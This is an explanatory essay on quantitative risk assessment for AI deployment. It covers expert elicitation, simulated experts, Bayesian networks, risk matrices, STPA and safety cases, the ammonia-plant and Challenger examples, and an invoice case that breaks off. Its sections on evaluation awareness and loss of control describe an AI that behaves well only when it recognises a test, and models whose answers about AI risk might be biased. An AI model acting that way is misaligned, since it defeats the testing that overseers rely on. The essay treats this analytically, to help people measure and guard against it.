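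Some answers suggest that the task was too long or too confusing. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value for a factor with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate the experts. The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also point to a statistical cause.

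An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 21, which gives a PERT mean of 5. The simulated expert estimates that AI will help a little and raises the most likely value to 2.5, but gives a much narrower range, from 1.5 to 4. The mean falls to about 2.6, so the modelled risk almost halves even though the expert judged that it had gone up.

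The cyber study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but its comparisons between attack steps may be more useful. For example, the experts' answers for the small-company scenario imply that attackers without AI fail more often at gaining extra access rights than at moving from one machine to another, and that the reverse is true for attackers using the AI of late 2025. A defender could use this to decide where to look first, even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten.

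### An average loss is not a bad year

The simulation produces a distribution of annual losses, but its spread shows only how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss. It leaves out how much losses vary from year to year, so an analyst can't read VaR and ES off it.

If all the experts were certain that an attack costs $10 million a year on average, the distribution would be a single point at $10 million, whether the attack causes that loss every year or a $1 billion loss once a century. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when losses are heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling tail risks separately. They also mention a remedy, left out for simplicity, in which the program would draw one expert's values for all the factors, simulate many individual years with those values, and repeat this for other draws. A firm that wants to compare the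 worst outcomes with and without AI would need this version.

The method also assumes that the uncertainties in different factors are independent within each expert's answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this assumption is common. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise correlations, so five parameters have 10 and ten have 45. Most current models avoid estimating these correlations by assuming independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

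Treating risk factors as independent when they are not can cause a large error in the expected loss. Suppose the loss is the product of four factors, and AI is equally likely to triple each one or leave it unchanged. Each factor then doubles on average, and if the factors are independent, the expected loss rises 16-fold. If all four instead depend on whether AI is useful to attackers, the loss either stays the same or rises 81-fold, so the expected loss rises 41-fold, even though each factor still doubles on average.

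Analysts can model the shared cause directly, as with the vendor outage in a workflow, instead of asking experts for 45 correlations. Experts would first estimate how useful the AI is likely to be to attackers, then estimate each factor twice, once assuming the AI is useful and once assuming it is useless.

### Risk bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that anyone can give precise probabilities for unprecedented events. They ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning roughly an order of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

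To identify risks, SaferAI models a few selected scenarios in detail, while Wisakanto and colleagues work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace pathways forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. A spreadsheet tool combines the results into a report card. This method should make it harder to overlook a type of failure, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

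Bands represent uncertainty better, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If a pathway has three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole pathway is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Bands are also too coarse for many comparisons with a baseline. If a clerk's errors cost a firm $200,000 a year and an AI's errors would cost $600,000, both could fall into a band from $100,000 to $1 million, which would hide the threefold difference. Bands work well for a first search for dangers that might be a thousand times worse than expected, but much less well for choosing between two ways of processing invoices.

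### Bayesian networks and thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on its direct causes. SaferAI uses one to combine its factors. Jackson and other researchers have instead proposed using one to represent attackers, defences and AI capabilities together and estimate whether the risk has crossed a threshold. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

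For example, suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a 5% chance per year of a serious breach. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that AI can write convincing scam emails on a large scale. If it can, the chance of a breach is 10%, and otherwise it is 2%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%, which is below the threshold.

Then a test gives a result that is three times as likely if the AI has this ability as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises from 30% to about 56%, and the chance of a breach rises to 6.5%, which is above the threshold. A better email filter that halves the chance of a breach, whether or not the AI has the ability, would lower the overall chance to about 3.3%. The network shows how one piece of evidence or one safeguard changes the total, though every number in it is still somebody's judgement.

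Large Bayesian networks need many expert judgements. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes, unless the analyst assumes a simpler relationship. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they don't easily represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

### Whether to ask about the steps or the total

A more basic objection is that splitting a risk into steps may make the estimate worse. In the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter suggests showing experts an AI system and asking what annual damage they expect. The commenter mainly worries that a fixed chain of steps leaves out whatever would change the answer most. For example, many more criminals may attempt attacks if they become very profitable, and companies and governments may spend heavily on defence if damage grows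 out of control. Multiplying separately estimated factors can't account for such reactions, which experts can consider when they estimate the total directly.

SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a total doesn't show where they disagree. Two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. SaferAI also cites a textbook's evidence that people estimate better when they answer more detailed questions, but admits that the research is old and may not apply here. The commenter answers that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the model that combines them. I think each is right about the weakness of the other's approach, and that it would be best to ask experts for both the narrow estimates and the total, which SaferAI says it hopes to try. If the steps imply a loss of $2 million and the same experts expect $20 million, somebody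 should find out what is missing from the steps before relying on either figure.

Breaking a risk into steps can also show what to monitor. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models malware that spreads by itself and destroys data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. It splits the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and draws on case studies and a pilot survey of experts. It identifies the main bottleneck as finding flaws in widely used software that let a program spread without anyone clicking on it. Readers who distrust the survey can still monitor whether AI systems are getting better at finding such flaws.

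### Evidence on calibration

Experts are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so their 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Checking this requires questions with known answers, which do not yet exist for the effects of future AI systems.

Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's mean. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were much more willing than others to allow that their colleagues might be right.

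The study notes that this is not evidence of accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. The test also penalises an expert who has good reasons for a confident minority view.

A direct test of calibration doesn't need many questions. Suppose experts give 90% intervals for ten quantities that the organiser can look up. A calibrated expert has only a 7% chance of missing three or more, while an expert whose intervals contain the truth 60% of the time has an 83% chance. The difficulty is choosing the questions, because an expert who is well calibrated on last year's ransomware payments may be badly calibrated on what an unreleased AI system will make possible.

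The workshop participants also raised the problem that few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm. They discussed using experienced forecasters instead, some of whom do as well as specialists on certain questions. It is unknown whether they would do as well on highly technical questions about AI.

### Simulated experts

Because experts are scarce and expensive, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. The model and the human experts started from the same baseline figures, which may explain part of the agreement.

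The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each 70% lower, the total is 97% lower, even with identical probabilities of success. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Neither group is known to be right, so this doesn't show that the simulated experts were too optimistic.

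The simulated experts also sometimes gave lower risk estimates for harder tasks. This was a logical error, because the instructions said that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too, so its effect on risk should never be smaller. They agreed with each other more than the human experts did, which may only mean that five characters played by one model vary less than nine people. Similarly, Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt did almost nothing to make a model's errors in code more independent.

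Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because an AI system that estimates the danger of AI systems is judging something very like itself. More capable systems might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. The workshop participants still wanted the approach tested, since the realistic alternative is often no estimate at all. A firm could use simulated experts to find unclear questions before paying people to answer them, which doesn't require the simulated answers to be right.

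### Checking the estimates against events

Analysts can check a model of flood damage against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and that waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Checking is hard even for cybercrime, which happens every day. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the data are too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI, because victims often don't report attacks and definitions keep changing.

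Suppose AI raises true losses by 20% in a year, while the share that victims report falls from 10% to 8%. Reported losses then fall by 4%. An analyst who compared the model with these figures would conclude that AI had made no difference, or had even reduced losses.

Predictions of very large changes are easier to test than smaller ones. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and nothing visible happens, something in the model is probably wrong. They also propose publishing predictions before experiments that compare people's hacking performance with and without AI. The results would test single steps of the model, but not the number of attackers or how the steps combine. SaferAI has not yet checked its cyber models against real incidents.

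The baseline is also becoming harder to establish. The workshop participants warned that data on attacks without AI will disappear as attackers adopt it for routine work. The same will happen in ordinary firms, because one that hasn't recorded how often its clerks make mistakes can't measure this once an AI has taken over the work.

The participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions. If the models rank safeguards in the same order, a decision-maker can rely on that ranking even when the totals differ widely. But the agreement means less if all the models draw on the same few experts. People behind SaferAI's method, the risk bands and the Bayesian networks helped write the paper, so its support for using many methods is unsurprising, though probably still sound.

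### Loss of control as the extreme case

Loss of control means that AI systems act in harmful ways and people can no longer stop or correct them. Researchers have no baseline without AI to compare this risk with and no past events to count. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to it, but researchers could still simulate it decades into the future.

Suppose three experts estimate the chance of losing control in any given year, from 2027 to 2070, assuming it hasn't happened before.

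| Expert | Chance per year | Chance by the end of 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| B | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| C | 2% | 59% |

A simulation that picks one of the three experts at random for each run gives an overall chance of about 21%. With a million runs, the random error is less than 0.1 percentage points, but this is only the error in averaging three opinions. The result would be 2.4% without expert C, and 27% if the researcher averaged all three experts' yearly chances before simulating.

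The simulation shows that Expert C's 2% a year amounts to 59% by 2070. C may not have realised this, and might want to revise one of the two figures. The simulation also shows that nearly the whole result depends on C, so examining C's reasons would be more useful than refining the model. But it can't make any of the three opinions more likely to be right. Events would settle the matter only slowly. If nothing had happened by the end of 2039, a Bayesian should have lowered the weight on C's view only from 33% to 28%.

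### What an ordinary firm can use

Much of this method exists to account for attackers. A firm that wants to know how an AI invoice reader will change its losses can test the reader on its own invoices and take the baseline from its own records. It doesn't need to estimate how many criminals there are or guess what a benchmark score implies. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as bias or labour market disruption.

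The same way of questioning people works well within a firm. A firm can ask its staff narrow questions, get a range as well as a best guess, and have them answer alone before the most senior person in the room speaks. It can keep each person's answers together in the simulation. It can also record the assumption behind each number and what would make the number out of date, such as a new version of the AI model. The workshop participants recommended updating a risk model when such changes occur, not just on fixed dates.

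Ordinary firms have an advantage over people who study catastrophes, because they soon find out whether their experts were right. A warehouse manager can ask supervisors every month for 90% intervals for next month's delays and breakdowns, and after a year will know whose intervals are too narrow. That record is less useful for judging their estimates of failures that happen once in ten years, on which supervisors get almost no feedback.

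The answers don't always have to be precise. If a maintenance engineer thinks that failures of Perrier's picking robots last between 40 and 90 units on average, every value in that range leads to the same conclusion (a lower average time but a worse tail), so the firm doesn't need a better estimate. If the range runs from 10 to 200, the firm shouldn't rely on the engineer's best guess and would do better to time some staged breakdowns.

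## Whether numbers improve on qualitative safety analysis

Supporters of quantitative risk assessment usually present it as an addition to qualitative safety analysis, not a replacement. Their argument has four premises:

1. Qualitative analysis finds hazards, but it can't add them up or weigh them against benefits.
2. A scenario model can do both.
3. The model's numbers are accurate enough to guide a decision.
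4. Organisations decide better with both methods than with either one alone.

### Rating hazards without probabilities

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell gives a priority, often shown in green, amber or red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists the attractions of risk matrices, including their simplicity and traffic-light colours, and notes that people praise them most when there is little data.

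In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. If more likely hazards tend to be less severe, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

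A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In an invented example, a matrix counts a hazard as likely if its yearly probability is above 50%, and as severe if the loss is above $500,000. The rating is high if the hazard is both, medium if it is only one, and low if it is neither. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 then gets a low rating, and a 10% chance of losing $650,000 gets a medium one. But the expected loss is $140,000 for the first and $65,000 for the second, so a manager who followed the ratings would deal with the smaller risk first. A firm faces the same problem when it compares a clerk's frequent small mistakes with an AI system's rare large ones.

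Replacing the colours with scores doesn't solve that problem. Suppose each step on the five-point likelihood and severity scales is a tenfold increase. A hazard with likelihood 5 and severity 1 then has the same expected loss as one with likelihood 3 and severity 3, because the scores add up to six in both cases. Multiplying the scores, as some versions of FMEA do, gives 5 for the first hazard and 9 for the second.

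### What STPA and safety cases do that a matrix does not

Cox's results show that rating scales are a poor substitute for numbers. The results aren't evidence against STPA or safety cases, which serve a different purpose.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding hazards, whereas a risk matrix can only rate hazards that somebody has already identified. In STPA, analysts take each instruction a controller can give and ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. They then look for ways each dangerous case could come about.

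A safety case breaks a claim such as "these robots are safe enough for this warehouse" into smaller claims, and gives arguments and evidence for each. It also lists defeaters, which are conditions under which an argument would fail. This lets a reader who disagrees challenge a particular step, which a cell marked "medium" in a risk matrix does not allow.

Neither method estimates total risk. An STPA might list 50 dangerous instructions without showing whether together they would cost more than the robots save. Often a firm doesn't need that estimate. If a $500 switch stops a robot whenever someone opens its cage, the firm should fit it without first estimating a probability. A total becomes useful for the hazards that remain after the cheap fixes.

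### What a scenario model adds

If each of those 50 instructions has an expected cost of $2,000 a year, the total is $100,000, which a manager can compare with the savings from the robots. Adding up the harms requires a common unit, however, and converting injuries into dollars takes a moral judgment that the model can't provide. If the firm counts injuries separately, it still has to weigh the two totals against each other.

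Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give further reasons to quantify. With numbers, an organisation can see at which step AI adds most to the likelihood or severity of harm and put its safeguards there. Analysts can split an estimate into parts and check the parts against incident data. They can also attach a confidence level to each estimate, which is hard to do with a colour rating. Touzet and colleagues don't claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than qualitative ones, and they warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

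### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

If risk estimates are accurate, separate teams that analyse the same plant should get similar results. Large disagreements mean that most of the estimates are wrong, though agreement wouldn't prove them right.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report on an EU project called ASSURANCE, in which seven expert teams from six countries analysed one ammonia storage plant. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy coordinated it with a Danish laboratory. (An earlier European exercise on an ammonia store also aimed to measure the uncertainties in such analyses and trace where they came from, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.)

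All seven teams found the most important hazards, although their lists differed substantially in detail. Six then estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. They first used their own assumptions, and later repeated the work with agreed values for inputs such as pipe length and the number of deliveries a year. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

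| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Agreed assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams at first analysed lengths of the 10-inch pipe ranging from 10 to 900 metres, and some assumed that it was in use nearly all year while one assumed only 20 hours. Once they agreed on the length and the hours of use, the spread fell to a factor of 6. For the truck's unloading arm, one team split the accident into four causes, found data for only one of them and guessed the other three, and the guesses dominated its result. Breaking a risk into more steps can therefore make an estimate worse when the extra steps have no data.

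Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. Their figures look worse, because the estimates for four of the eleven accidents still differ by a factor of more than 100, and the agreed assumptions made the gap much wider for the truck's tank.

The teams agreed more closely on which accidents were most likely. Using the shared assumptions, all six ranked the ship's unloading arm first, although their estimates for it ranged from once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years. Their agreement on the lower rankings was weaker. When one team recalculated, its estimate for the truck's tank rose from the lowest of its eleven to the fourth highest.

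Some of the agreement also came from shared data. Three teams gave exactly the same frequency for a break in the plant's feed pipe, apparently because they all started from a generic rate of one break per 10 million metres of pipe a year. An error in that rate would therefore affect all three estimates.

The seventh team estimated no frequencies. It counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen, and its ranking differed sharply from the others'. It ranked an accident with the truck's tank among the most likely and one with the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, while most of the other teams did the opposite. It agreed with most of them that the refrigerated tank was among the least likely to rupture. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. One barrier that fails one time in 10,000 is better than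 three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten, because all three fail together one time in 1,000. This supports the premise that qualitative methods can't weigh hazards, though no accident record shows which ranking was right.

### Disagreements about the damage

The teams also disagreed about how far the ammonia would spread. For a burst pressurised tank on a calm day, their estimates of the distance at which 1% of people would die ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A town planner who wanted to keep houses out of that zone would have to clear very different amounts of land depending on which team's estimate they used.

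Some of these differences arose because teams defined terms differently. For the large refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the ammonia escapes at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. The phrase "the AI system fails" in a scenario model is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean a crash or a month of wrong answers, and the losses from each would be very different.

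The choice of team didn't affect whether the plant met the Dutch limit that the organisers used as a test. Under that limit, an accident that happens once in 100,000 years may kill at most 10 people. The six teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, so all of them put the plant over the limit. The organisers had invented a denser population around the plant than it really had, to make differences easier to see.

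### The space shuttle

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and lost one about every 274 years.

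The 24 earlier flights were too few to show whose failure estimate was right, because even at the engineers' rate there was a 79% chance that all of them would succeed. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two in that many missions is about 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers'.

The case shows how dangerous a number can be when nobody asks where it came from, but also how numbers can reveal disagreement. Two groups can both call a risk "low" for years without noticing that they disagree, but a thousandfold gap between their estimates is hard to overlook.

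### How accurate is accurate enough

How accurate an estimate must be depends on how close the options are. If an AI system saves a firm $1 million a year and its failures would cost an estimated $800,000, an error of 30% could reverse the decision. If the estimated cost were only $1,000, even a very rough estimate would be good enough.

One ammonia team gave the highest frequency estimate for seven of the eleven accidents. A general tendency to estimate high does little harm when a team ranks hazards against each other, but it matters when the firm compares the team's estimates with a fixed limit.

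The third premise therefore holds only for some decisions. The ammonia results suggest that analysts can use numbers to identify the most likely accidents and to show that a risk is far above a limit. The results give little reason to trust a figure when a factor-of-10 error would change the decision. Chemical engineers also had handbooks of failure rates, which don't exist for most AI components, so estimates for AI will probably vary more.

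### Accidents in which nothing fails

Like Kroll and colleagues, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. Touzet and colleagues accept this and conclude that analysts can't simply add up separate failure probabilities. They propose Bayesian networks and copulas instead.

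These tools help only after someone has noticed an interaction. In the following invented example, STPA finds one, and a simulation then shows how much it matters.

A warehouse is considering robots for order picking. Its simulation includes slow days and mechanical breakdowns, and it gives the robots a lower mean daily cost than manual picking ($9,000 against $10,000) and a lower 95% Expected Shortfall ($13,400 against $14,000). The manual figures already include accidents.

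An STPA then examines the instruction that sends a robot into an aisle. Workers close an aisle in the software before they restock it. But the software updates its map of closed aisles only every five minutes, so it can send a robot into an aisle where someone is already working. No component has failed, so the simulation has no term for this event and gives it a probability of zero.

The warehouse can estimate how often the software would send a robot into a closed aisle. Workers close an aisle 20 times a day, and the map is out of date for an average of 2.5 minutes after each closure. If the software sends a robot into any given aisle about once every 50 minutes, it will give about one unsafe instruction a day (20 × 2.5/50). The robot's own sensors should stop it before it hits anyone, so the risk depends on how often they fail to. Suppose a collision costs $500,000 on average.

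| Share of unsafe instructions that end in a collision | Mean daily cost | 95% Expected Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the model | $9,000 | $13,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $9,005 | $13,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $9,050 | $14,400 |
| 1 in 500 | $10,000 | $33,000 |
| Manual picking, for comparison | $10,000 | $14,000 |

The new term barely affects the mean unless the sensors are bad, but the tail is much more sensitive. The robots have a worse expected shortfall than manual picking if more than about 1 in 16,500 unsafe instructions ends in a collision. By the rule of three, it would take almost 50,000 trials without a collision to show that the sensors are better than that.

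Updating the map every six seconds would be much easier. It would cut unsafe instructions to one every 50 days, and the sensors would then need to stop the robot in at least 329 of 330 cases. The firm could demonstrate that reliability with about 1,000 trials using a dummy, without a failure. STPA alone might also have led the firm to update the map more often, but it wouldn't have shown that the change cuts the required testing by a factor of 50.

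The software logs every instruction, so the frequency of this interaction can be measured. Leveson's objection still applies to interactions that are harder to count, such as when a supervisor gradually stops checking the robots because they have never hit anyone, which leaves no such record.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Scenario models leave out whatever their builders didn't think of. For this reason, participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current models give only a lower bound on risk. Such a bound can still help an organisation find the main paths to harm or compare safeguards, but it is less suited to showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound.

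Comparing AI with a baseline adds another problem, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a bound. Suppose a model puts yearly losses at $100,000 for a manual process and $80,000 for an AI process. If it leaves out $5,000 of manual losses and $40,000 of AI losses, the AI process actually loses $15,000 more a year. The omissions are likely to be larger for the AI process, since the firm has had years to learn how the manual process goes wrong.

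Analysts can calculate how large an overlooked loss would have to be to change the conclusion, even though they can't estimate its actual size. In this example, the AI process stops being better if the model omits $20,000 more in losses from the AI process than from the manual one. A manager can then ask whether a gap that large seems plausible for a system the firm has used for a month. Doing an STPA before the simulation makes large omissions less likely but can't rule them out.

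### False precision

The workshop participants also worried that detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy. As with risk bands, multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If each of five factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 243 times too high or too low.

One reply is to report a range instead of a single figure, but this works only if the range is wide enough, and experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues note that in an early European exercise on the reliability of engineering systems, individual teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the spread of estimates between teams. A firm with only one team sees only the narrow range. With little extra work, it can check whether that range is realistic by asking a second team to estimate a few important figures without seeing the first team's.

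A second reply is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary the inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. If a large change in an input hardly changes the result, an error in that input matters less. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the method may instead show that the conclusion changes within the plausible range of inputs. The firm then knows that its model can't answer the question yet. It would not have learned this from a single figure.

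A third reply is to state results conditionally. The claim "the robots have a lower tail risk" is hard to check as it stands, but the warehouse can test both conditions if the claim adds "if the map updates every six seconds and the sensors miss fewer than 1 person in 330". The warehouse can also see when the result no longer applies, for example after a software update that slows down the map. The managers' figure for the shuttle would have been easier to challenge in this form.

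### AI that adapts or recognises a test

Past frequencies are a good guide only if the future resembles the past. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing. A simple model treats every attack as independent and equally likely to succeed, but attackers learn from their failures.

Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the chance stays the same, 30 attempts have a 26% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the chance by 0.1 percentage points, 30 attempts have a 53% chance. Records of first attempts alone would show the same 1% success rate in both cases.

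The workshop participants also raised the concern that an AI system may behave differently when it is tested, known as evaluation awareness, which would affect the test results used in risk models. Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If a tester runs 30,000 trials without a failure, only the 3,000 that the system mistook for normal work are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the system recognises every test, testers cannot learn how it behaves in use, however many trials they run.

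If a system might behave differently when it recognises a test, a firm can mix test cases into ordinary work so that they look the same as real ones, and check a random sample of real outputs. It can also calculate how many tests the system would have to recognise before the decision changed. More trials of the original kind would not solve the problem. Adaptation by attackers is harder to handle because the risk model needs an assumption about how fast they learn. Jackson and colleagues point out that modelling such reactions adds many more uncertain inputs. As an alternative, they describe keeping the model simple and updating it often.

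Qualitative analysis has these problems too. A safety case that relies on test results is only as reliable as the tests. STPA depends less on past behaviour, because analysts consider what would happen if the AI gave a dangerous instruction, however unlikely that seems. In the warehouse, a physical barrier between robots and people would work whether or not the AI had recognised that it was being tested.

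### Risk models as evidence in a safety case

Touzet and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both recommend that risk models supply evidence for a safety case, which then organises it into an argument. (The two papers share two authors, so their agreement counts for less than it would between independent groups.)

In the warehouse, the main claim might be that the robots are at least as safe as manual picking. It would depend on three smaller claims: that the firm has found the important hazards (supported by the STPA), that their combined risk is no higher than before (supported by the simulation), and that the safeguards work (supported by the trials with a dummy). If someone later discovers a new hazard, this structure shows which figures to recalculate.

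Touzet and colleagues explain why a safety case can't replace a risk model. People writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence that makes a convincing argument, while risk modelers try to trace every important path to harm. Safety cases also often replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one. For example, "the robot won't hit anyone" might become "the robot stopped for the dummy in 1,000 trials", which doesn't show whether it would stop for a child who has wandered into the warehouse.

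Leveson has criticised safety cases more severely. In Touzet and colleagues' account, she argues that people who set out to prove a system safe notice the evidence for safety and overlook the rest, and that they would do better to try to show that it is unsafe. A risk model can help, since building one means working out how people get hurt. But a team that wants approval can choose favourable numbers, so a model doesn't remove the bias unless someone independent checks it.

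Some researchers have tried to put probabilities on the safety case. If the main claim depends on 20 smaller claims all being true, and the firm is 95% sure of each independently, it can be only 36% sure of them all. To be 95% sure of the main claim, it would need to be about 99.7% sure of each smaller one. Touzet and colleagues note that a risk model made of many factors has much the same difficulty, so quantifying both the safety case and the risk model doesn't make a weak claim stronger.

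They also surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements. A fixed requirement for the warehouse might be that no robot can move in an aisle while its gate is open, whatever the expected savings. The firm would then use the model for the remaining risks. Touzet and colleagues think it is hard to guarantee that advanced AI will meet such requirements, because nobody can fully inspect how it reaches its decisions. A warehouse can often avoid this problem by having the gate enforce the requirement instead of the AI.

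### Whether organisations decide better with both

These papers offer only indirect evidence for the fourth premise, that organisations make better decisions when they use both methods. Touzet and colleagues point to nuclear power and aviation, which became much safer as they made risk management routine, and credit risk modelling with part of the improvement. It is hard to tell how much modelling contributed, because both industries also improved their equipment and training over the same decades. Banking is a less encouraging example, because regulators stopped letting banks use their own models of operational losses to calculate capital requirements.

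Jackson and colleagues base their argument on the different strengths of the two methods and don't compare actual decisions. They also observe that building a model is useful before it produces any numbers, because it clarifies assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. This is a good reason to build one, but the benefit may come from weeks of careful thought rather than from the probabilities.

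Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices, a qualitative method, improve decisions, although national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them. A firm that avoids numbers because they are unproven may therefore be relying on qualitative methods that are just as unproven.

Researchers could test whether numbers improve decisions by giving many teams the same decision about a simulated operation whose true losses the researchers know. Every team would do an STPA. One group would stop there, a second would spend extra time discussing the analysis, and a third would spend the same extra time building a scenario model. If 60% of teams chose the better option without a model and 75% with one, the researchers would need about 150 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the teams given only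 extra discussion time did as well as those with a model, firms could skip the scenario model.

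## How an organisation could carry out the assessment

Suppose a company pays 1,000 supplier invoices a day and is considering using an AI system to process them. Processing an invoice costs $10 manually and $8 with AI. In rare cases the AI pays a fraudulent invoice, which costs a further $5,000. The company wants to know whether saving $2 per invoice is worth that risk.

### Boundary, losses and baseline

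The analysts first decide what counts as part of the system, which should include every step whose work or losses the AI could change, even in other departments. If the AI sends 3% of invoices back to the purchasing department and each query takes $10 of staff time, the saving falls from $2.00 to $1.70 a run. The analysts would miss this if they looked only at the invoice team. Contracts can also move losses without removing them. If the vendor agrees to pay $4,000 of each failure, the company is better off, but the fraud still costs the company and the vendor $5,000 in total.

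Next they choose one unit of loss, here dollars, and a period over which to add up losses. The period matters more than it seems, as the monthly figures below show.

The analysts list hazards before they estimate probabilities, for the reasons given in the comparison with qualitative analysis. By applying STPA to the payment step, they might find that the AI can pay an invoice twice after a network fault, or accept new bank details from a fraudster. For each hazard, they install a cheap safeguard, add a term to the model or record why they left the hazard out.

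The company has to measure the baseline while clerks still do the work. Clerks also pay some fraudulent invoices. If this happens once in 10,000 runs and the $10 cost of a manual run leaves it out, the real cost is $10.50, and the AI's advantage is $2.50 instead of $2.00. The calculations below assume that the $10 already includes such mistakes.

### Recording where each number came from

A short register of inputs lets somebody else check the model later. For the invoice system it might look like this:

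| Input | Value | Source | Out of date when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a manual run | $10 | Last year's accounts | Wages or the mix of invoices change |
| Cost of an AI run | $8 | Vendor's price and a one-month trial | The price changes |
| Cost of a failure | $5,000 | Three past frauds | Payment limits change |
| Failure rate | Unknown | The company's own test | The model changes |
| Share of failures that a reviewer catches | 80% | Assumption | Reviewers or their workload change |

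The register shows that the estimated cost of a failure is based on three cases and the estimate of the reviewers' success on none. Without the register, people tend to forget how little evidence these estimates have. *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a similar problem in investigations of cyberattacks, where early accounts tend to become the accepted record and errors in AI-written analysis can end up in risk assessments.

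### The break-even failure rate

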